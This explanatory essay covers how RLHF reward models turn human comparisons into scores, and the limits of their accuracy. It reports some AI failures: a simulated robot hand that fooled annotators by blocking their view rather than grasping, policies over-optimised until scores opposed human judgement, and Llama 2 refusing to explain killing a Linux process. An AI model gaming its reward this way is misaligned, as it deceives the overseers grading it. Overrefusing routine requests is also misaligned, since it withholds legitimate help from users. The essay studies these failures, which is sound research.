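# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback anchor models to human preferences? Reward models, their accuracy and its limits

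## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what would anchoring mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare answers that a language model has written and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and turns each prediction into a score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. They use RLHF when a goal is hard to write down but easy to recognise. For example, nobody has a formula for a funny reply, but most people can tell which of two replies they find funnier.

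In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, but a likely continuation of web text may be a poor answer to a question. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two remedies. A developer can train the model to imitate examples of good answers, without stating what makes them good, or can try to infer the aim behind people's judgements and train the model towards that aim. RLHF takes the second approach, which assumes that a numerical score can express what the user wants and that a neural network can approximate this score.

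*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the modern form of the idea, using games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned a reward from those choices while an agent trained on that reward. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of every kind. The resulting models, named InstructGPT, were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and ChatGPT followed later that year. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human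 Feedback* (2025), Lambert credits RLHF with ChatGPT's success, but in the book's November 2026 version he counts it as just one of three methods that developers apply after pretraining. The others are imitation of example answers and training on verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test.

### One prompt through the three steps

Ouyang and colleagues list sample prompts, including a request for a short story about a bear who visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. Plain GPT-3 handled such requests badly. When the researchers prompted it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments.

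**Demonstrations.** One of about 40 contractors writes a good bear story. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers train GPT-3 to imitate this and other demonstrations, on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible answer. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, and in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the *reference policy* and measure later changes against it.

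**Comparisons.** Models from the project write four to nine bear stories, and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of nine stories contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractor did not write the prompt and has to guess from its text alone what the customer wanted. A reward model with 6 billion parameters is trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It learns to give an answer to a prompt a single number, higher for the answers that contractors preferred.

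**Reinforcement learning.** From here on, no human reads the stories. The policy writes a new story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The InstructGPT team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step, with about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Lambert explains in the book's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that PPO needs another network, the value function, to estimate how good each token was. PPO uses that estimate to calculate whether an answer was better than expected, and it limits each update to keep training stable.

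Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. But most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of answers from the supervised models, so the reward model learned mainly from those answers and then scored answers from the policy being trained with reinforcement learning.

### The objective and its solution

The reinforcement learning step does not simply maximise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

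$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi$ writes, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. $\beta$ is the penalty for each nat.

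Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

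The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one.

A toy case shows the role of $\beta$. Suppose only three bear stories are possible. One is plain, one is livelier, and one is florid but leaves out the bear's return home. Suppose also that the reward model overrates florid prose and scores the defective story highest.

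| Story | Reward | Reference policy | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 70% | 65% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Livelier | 1 | 25% | 28% | 39% | 8.4% |
| Florid, bear never goes home | 2 | 5% | 7% | 21% | 91.2% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

With a large $\beta$ the policy barely changes, so the people who ranked the stories have little influence on it. A small $\beta$ lets the policy mostly produce the story that the reward model scores highest, which in this example is the wrong one. Because the objective has no term for whether the reward is correct, a middling $\beta$ limits the damage from a wrong score by also limiting the benefit from a correct one.

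The multiplication also means that an answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. Actual models rarely assign an exact zero, but RLHF still mostly reweights what a model can already do. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, similarly describes training that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The formula gives the ideal solution, which PPO only approaches by trial and error, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and there are far too many to add up.

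### Two shortcuts and a yardstick

The simplest way to use human comparisons without PPO is *best-of-N*, in which researchers sample N answers to the prompt, score them all with the reward model, and keep the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. A larger N selects more strongly for a high score, so researchers can raise N, as Stiennon and colleagues did, to see how far they can push the score before quality suffers.

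*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the ideal policy. The reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio between that policy and the reference, plus a term containing $Z(x)$. This term is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between them. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the reference and lowering the other's. This requires no separate reward model or sampling during training, but it still depends on the same human choices.

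*Reward-model accuracy* is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model ranks the answer labelled better first. Random guessing between two answers gets 50% on average. Ouyang and colleagues measured about 72% for annotators whose comparisons were used to train the reward model, in a task where annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The measure is useful but crude because it depends only on which answer scores higher, while the policy also depends on how much higher. If the florid story's score rose from 2 to 20, accuracy would stay the same, but even at $\beta = 5$ the policy would give that story about 73% of the probability.

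### Three tests of an anchor

The claim that RLHF anchors a model to human preferences means that RLHF ties the model's behaviour to what people prefer. This claim combines three conditions, and a model can meet one while failing another.

Anchoring requires the reward to come from human judgement. InstructGPT's reward did so indirectly, through the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues identify three groups whose judgement was involved: their annotators, the OpenAI researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source. Other methods deliberately drop the human source. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training on AI feedback, in which an existing model supplies the preferences. People may like the resulting model very much, even though it was not trained on their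 approval.

Anchoring also requires that raising the reward keeps raising human approval. Human comparisons do not guarantee this, because the policy is trained to raise the reward model's scores, which are only predictions of human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers to different degrees against one early reward model trained on human comparisons. Annotators preferred the lightly optimised summaries to those from the starting model, but liked the summaries less and less as optimisation increased further, until the scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

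People can also mistakenly approve of behavior they don't want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The annotators judged flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which won their approval because it looked like reaching for the object, but it didn't learn the grasp they wanted.

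Finally, the behaviour has to hold in situations unlike training. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was English, yet the model could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. It did worse when a question rested on a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few such questions. Better rewards alone would not ensure that behaviour holds outside training. Casper and colleagues point out that a policy can receive perfectly correct rewards and still learn a wrong goal that happened to coincide with the right one in training.

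### Why expect an anchor, and why doubt it

Ouyang and colleagues give the best early grounds for optimism. They hired a second group of annotators who had produced none of the training data and had not passed the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Reward models trained on some annotators predicted the choices of others with about 70% accuracy, only three points lower than for the annotators they were trained on. So the training had captured more than the individual tastes of a few annotators, although both groups came through the same hiring firms and the test provides little evidence about the wider public. Christiano and colleagues gave more general reasons to expect comparisons to work. People can recognise good behaviour that they could never demonstrate, and fresh comparisons during training stop an agent from exploiting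 weak spots in the learned reward. Even Casper and colleagues grant that a reward learned from people can be harder to game than one that a programmer writes by hand.

Casper and colleagues separate problems that better RLHF could fix, such as careless annotators, from those they consider fundamental, which would need another method or extra safeguards. The fundamental problems include that people cannot judge difficult work reliably, that reward models learn from what people approve of, which may not benefit them, and that a reward model can fit correctly labelled data and still score new answers wrongly. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) focus on how the stages of the process fit together. Developers train the reward model to agree with annotators, train the policy to increase reward, and evaluate the finished model on something else, and they tend to assume that progress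 on one means progress on the others. Lambert and Calandra call this *objective mismatch*. Their example is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, as if the request were about killing a person. They argue that DPO merges the reward model with the policy but does not change the choice of data or the evaluation.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, and Lambert and Calandra accept that the existing objective works well enough to deserve heavy investment. They disagree about how far a developer can train a policy away from the answers that people compared before the score stops tracking their preferences.

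## What do human comparisons measure?

A reward model learns human preferences from people's comparisons of answers, so RLHF can anchor a policy to those preferences only as far as the comparisons capture them. In each comparison, one person chooses between answers, usually for pay and under a developer's instructions. How far that choice expresses a preference depends on who the person is, what the developer asks for, and whether the person can tell which answer is better.

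### How developers collect comparisons

Two early projects chose and instructed their raters differently. The InstructGPT contractors worked from detailed written instructions and had to pass a screening test, which checked among other things whether they ranked answers much as the researchers did. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It recruited them on the online freelance marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and favoured those who wrote well and held varied conversations. It did not select workers by how often they agreed with anyone else. A worker typed a request, read two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and carried on the conversation from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke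 bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer.

Instructions can change which answer a person chooses without changing their tastes. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For *BeaverTails* (2023), 70 full-time crowdworkers labelled answers for safety. At first they and the researchers disagreed about what made an answer harmless, for instance on marijuana legalisation and gun control. After the researchers revised their criteria, agreement rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%. The labels became more reliable, but they also moved closer to the researchers' own view of harm.

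Annotators usually record how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie option in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The InstructGPT team encouraged annotators to mark ties between similar answers, then dropped the tied pairs before training. Comparisons are also only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

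The answers should come from the model being trained or a close relative, because models write differently and the reward model will have to score the trained model's answers. Bai and colleagues therefore made roughly weekly updates, over about five weeks, to the models their workers talked to. Developers now often buy comparisons from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a small contract that lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000, and says buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. He also reports that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods behind it. The mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is also unknown, so most of what researchers know about comparisons comes from older projects and academic datasets.

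### Agreement between annotators, and the ceiling it sets

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a second group of annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time. In Anthropic's project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

Disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be, since it cannot match two people who choose differently. Take a comparison in which a share $q$ of annotators, at least half of them, would choose answer A. Two annotators picked at random both choose A with probability $q^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-q)^2$, so the probability that they agree is

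$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The best possible predictor always picks A, and it matches a random annotator with probability $q$.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on how $q$ varies from one comparison to the next. Suppose everybody makes the same choice on 46% of comparisons, and people split evenly on the other 54%. Two annotators then agree on all of the clear comparisons and half of the rest, or 46% + 27% = 73%. The best predictor also gets the clear ones right and half of the rest, so it scores 73%. If every comparison is instead equally hard, the same 73% agreement rate means that $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$, which gives $q \approx 0.84$, and the best predictor scores 84%.

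Every other mixture falls between these two cases. Write $d = 2q - 1$ for the margin between the two answers, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. With bars for averages over all comparisons,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + \overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + \overline{d}}{2}$$

Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is between $\overline{d^2}$ and the square root of $\overline{d^2}$. With 73% agreement, $\overline{d^2}$ is 0.46, which again gives a ceiling between 73% and 84%.

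The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models, about 72% on annotators whose labels they were trained on and 70% on new ones, is just below this range. If most comparisons were either obvious or coin flips, the reward models had almost nothing left to learn about these people. If difficulty was more even, a better model could have predicted up to 12 percentage points more of their choices. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish between these cases. Researchers would need many people to label the same comparisons, but most of InstructGPT's were labelled only once to save money. The calculation also treats annotators as interchangeable, so a model that knew who was choosing could exceed the ceiling.

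A reward model with 72% accuracy may therefore be wrong about fewer than 28% of comparisons, because it can correctly predict what most people would choose and still disagree with the person who labeled the test item. Bai and colleagues found a hint of this in a sample of about 320 comparisons. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. Training on many workers' choices may have averaged out some of their individual mistakes, but it would not average out a mistake that most of them shared.

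*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets at anywhere from very low to nearly 50%. A set of two-way choices with 50% of its labels wrong carries no information. But researchers need a right answer to call a label wrong, and the paper acknowledges that preference data often has none. Some of the "noise" may be minority taste, which a reward model that merges everyone's choices into one score cannot distinguish from error.

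### Choices without a preference behind them

The ceiling calculation assumes that annotators have preferences and report them, with some randomness. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave more or less random answers. People answer because someone asked, even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds and look for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They examine 44 cases in which one annotator scored the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

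| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example of one annotator's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, only a duty to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
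| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, sometimes not yet settled | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts do not show how common each kind is in general. In a wider check of 683 pairs of near-identical PRISM items, each pair scored by the same person, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs (20%).

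The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technical wording of much the same request.

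The less consistent half of annotators also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging scores would reduce random error but not this bias. The more consistent half wasn't necessarily right, since someone who calls nearly everything harmful may also look consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a small annotation project to see whether any of this would change a training label. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view on whether it was harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed results, 17 prompts flipped when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. Because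 narrowing the pool in either direction changed some labels, the result is good evidence that a five-person majority depends on which five people a developer hires, but weaker evidence that the inconsistent annotators got those prompts wrong.

Both datasets contain scores for single items, whereas RLHF mostly relies on choices between answers. Someone who scores two answers 60 and 40 on Monday, then 80 and 60 on Friday, has raised both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF judgements probably reflect stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better. They worry about judgements of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value, where developers also most want to know what people think. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

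Checking consistency by repeating a question also won't reveal whether annotators interpret it the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet each can answer with perfect consistency.

### Crowdworkers and experts

If people's choices depend on who they are, developers need to know how much it matters whom they hire. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two experts on a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. MultiPref allows ties, which leaves more room to disagree than a choice between two answers, but the rate is still high for people hired for their judgement.

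Experts and crowdworkers favour opposite answers on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for ties and split votes. Jha avoids this problem by focusing on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even on these presumably easier pairs, the two groups reached different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

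Yet both groups' labels put the six models in the same order. A model's rank depends on its average over thousands of comparisons, so much of the disagreement cancels out. The matching order was also partly luck, because switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were less than one point apart. Jha calculates that the switch had a 28% chance of changing the rank of at least one of the six models. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance would be 86%.

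Jha suspects that a reward model learns the disagreement that a ranking doesn't show, because it is trained on the individual comparisons, but he did not train one to test this. The effect probably depends on the kind of disagreement. Random differences should partly cancel during training, much as they do in a ranking. But if crowdworkers consistently prefer something that experts don't, the reward model will learn to score it higher.

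In Jha's data, experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality (51%) as when they were close (48%). This is a rough test, since a strong model can give a poor answer and the count includes pairs decided by a tie-breaking rule. But it suggests that the choice of whom to hire as judges affects comparisons even when one model is much better than the other.

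### Length, confidence and unchecked facts

Annotators often reward things that are easier to see than quality. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although they could have found this out by clicking the links.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much such errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

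The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and more of them in assertive answers, even though they were told to look facts up. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't prove a bias, because good answers may sound more assertive because they are good. The missed errors are stronger evidence, though the researchers who supplied the reference labels knew what they were looking for. The answers came from 2023 models, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current models.

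Length also influences people's choices. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, found that annotators leaned towards the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and towards the shorter one when it was very large, although neither tendency was strong.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the extra words contain. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 67% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse which was longer and collected 300 new judgements. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original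 above-chance preference for better work was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. They also warn against treating all of this as bias, because a careful legal analysis often needs more words to cover exceptions and unusual cases.

The lawyers spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison, though they had up to 20. Yang and colleagues suggest that this speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66% of the time, even though all of them had professional training. The lawyers mostly read different versions of the documents, which would lower this figure somewhat.

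Crowdworkers face the same pressures with less knowledge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 of them assess 900 answers from AI assistants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance, each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. When the researchers reviewed cases where the workers and an AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI, and they suggested that the workers may have lacked the subject knowledge or the time. Saving effort can affect labels in simpler tasks too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected an AI system's labels showed a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

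## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score?

A comparison records only which answer someone picked, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the policy might write, including answers that nobody has compared. To produce those numbers, a reward model needs a rule for how much better one answer is than another and for how to handle disagreement between people. The comparisons alone don't determine that rule, so the scores depend heavily on the formula that developers fit to them.

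### Fitting the score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The last layer of a language model converts an internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace that layer with one that converts the same representation into a single number, which is meaningless until they train the model.

Training needs a formula that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

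$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred when the gap is 1, and a 95% chance when it is 3.

Developers then adjust the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$, they minimise the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of that choice:

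$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}\right)$$

Suppose that early in training, the florid bear story, in which the bear never goes home, scores 0.5 and the livelier one scores 0.2. An annotator picks the livelier story. The formula gave that choice a probability of 42.6%, so the loss is 0.854. Each score then moves by the step size times the probability of the opposite choice, 57.4%. With a step size of 0.5, the livelier story's score rises by 0.287 to 0.487, and the florid story's score falls by the same amount to 0.213. The probability of the annotator's choice is now 56.8%, and the loss has fallen to 0.565. If the livelier story had already been 3 points ahead, the same step size would have moved each score by only 0.024.

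In practice, the step changes the two scores by adjusting the network's weights. Those weights also produce the scores of all other answers, so when the livelier story's score rises, the scores of similar stories tend to rise too. This lets a reward model score answers that nobody has compared, but it can also cause errors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can score one answer below another even when every annotator preferred the first. This happens when the weights that best fit the bulk of the comparisons get that pair wrong. The proof doesn't establish how often this occurs.

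### What the comparisons leave open

People compare answers to the same prompt, so the data determine only the gaps between those answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves these gaps unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and a bear story that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2. This doesn't affect the reinforcement learning objective, since a constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. But a developer who discards every answer below a fixed score is relying on an absolute level of quality that the comparisons don't measure.

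The score also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores depends on how many people choose each answer, so 60% support gives a gap of 0.41 and 99% gives 4.6. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a story without a typo, the gap will be large. If half the annotators love an answer and the other half are appalled by it, the gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot distinguish those two populations, but report that two can be enough under certain assumptions. They also report that the time someone takes to choose gives some information about the strength of their preference.

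The comparisons also don't record people's reasons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or what they were asked to judge. They tested its effect on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They also collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

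| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets received no information about which standard an annotator had applied, so it learned a blend of the standards. Many of the harmful answers were helpful in the narrow sense that they did what the prompt asked, and in a quarter of cases that was enough for a higher score.

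### Whose preferences win when people differ

When annotators have different tastes, the best-fitting scores may not describe any of them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say the reward model then represents a "mythical user". Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what this user prefers. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. This result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a score for each answer that can be set independently.

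Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. A majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. But everyone prefers B to C. So A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), and C wins 20%. The reward model puts B first. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and they imply the following predictions:

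| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's total is right. A's two predictions add up to 120%, as do the true figures. The totals match because the update rule raises an answer's score when it wins more often than predicted and lowers it when it wins less often, so the scores stop changing only when predicted and actual wins match for every answer. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

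The result also depends on which answers people see. If developers draw the answers for each comparison at random from a pool, B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A comes first when C makes up less. Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different wordings, so many versions of C in the pool could put B ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives near-duplicates less weight, though someone must then define how similar two answers have to be to count as near-duplicates. Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would drop to last and A would win.

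B may be the right winner, because the majority may find A and B almost equally good while the minority can't stand A. Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, though critics object that these can be bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this as one reason why chatbots can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training.

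With only two answers, Borda count is majority rule, which can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose the information lowers the benefit to each of the well-off 80% by one point and raises it for each of the other 20% by twenty points. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2 points but loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

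Some developers unintentionally replace Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. This happens when several people label each comparison and the developer fits the reward model only to the majority's choice. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. This routine data-cleaning step can therefore change which answer the policy learns to give.

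Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, extend this defence to the common case in which only one person labels each pair. They prove that if some answer won all its recorded comparisons, the reward model will rank it first. But each of those wins is a single annotator's choice, which may not match the population's majority. If a different random person labelled each of the three pairs in the example, B would win both its comparisons 40% of the time and A would do so 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, so no answer would win both.

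### A correct score can still give lopsided answers

The policy doesn't have to pick a single winner, since it assigns a probability to every answer. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. Exactly 60% of people prefer the answer "coffee" and 40% prefer "tea", and the reward model has learned this perfectly. The gap between the two scores is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. By the solution to the KL-penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of coffee under the reference policy by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The policy then suggests coffee this often:

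| Coffee under the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

The policy matches the split in people's preferences only when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy gives the responses equal probability. If $\beta$ is much smaller, the penalty is weak and the policy almost always produces the response that a modest majority prefers. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy's probabilities.

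In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the policy practically never gives the answer that a minority prefers. Using two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, as reference policies, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences between the same answers were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of the difference, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one.

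Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. In theory, this makes the policy's probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives coffee exactly 60%. But the bonus also rewarded gibberish, since almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference policy, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This version reduced the mismatch between the policy's probabilities and the preferences implied by the reward model by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B. Because the mismatch was measured against the reward model, the experiment doesn't show whether the policy represented people's preferences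 any better.

It is also not always desirable for the policy to match the split in annotators' preferences. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts whose answer depends on opinion or taste. If 40% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a sum, the policy should not give that answer 40% of the time. Nor should it reproduce careless or random choices. Concentrating on the majority's answer is unfair if a 60/40 split reflects two groups with different tastes, but sensible if it reflects one group that makes many mistakes.

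### How far can the result fall below the best average?

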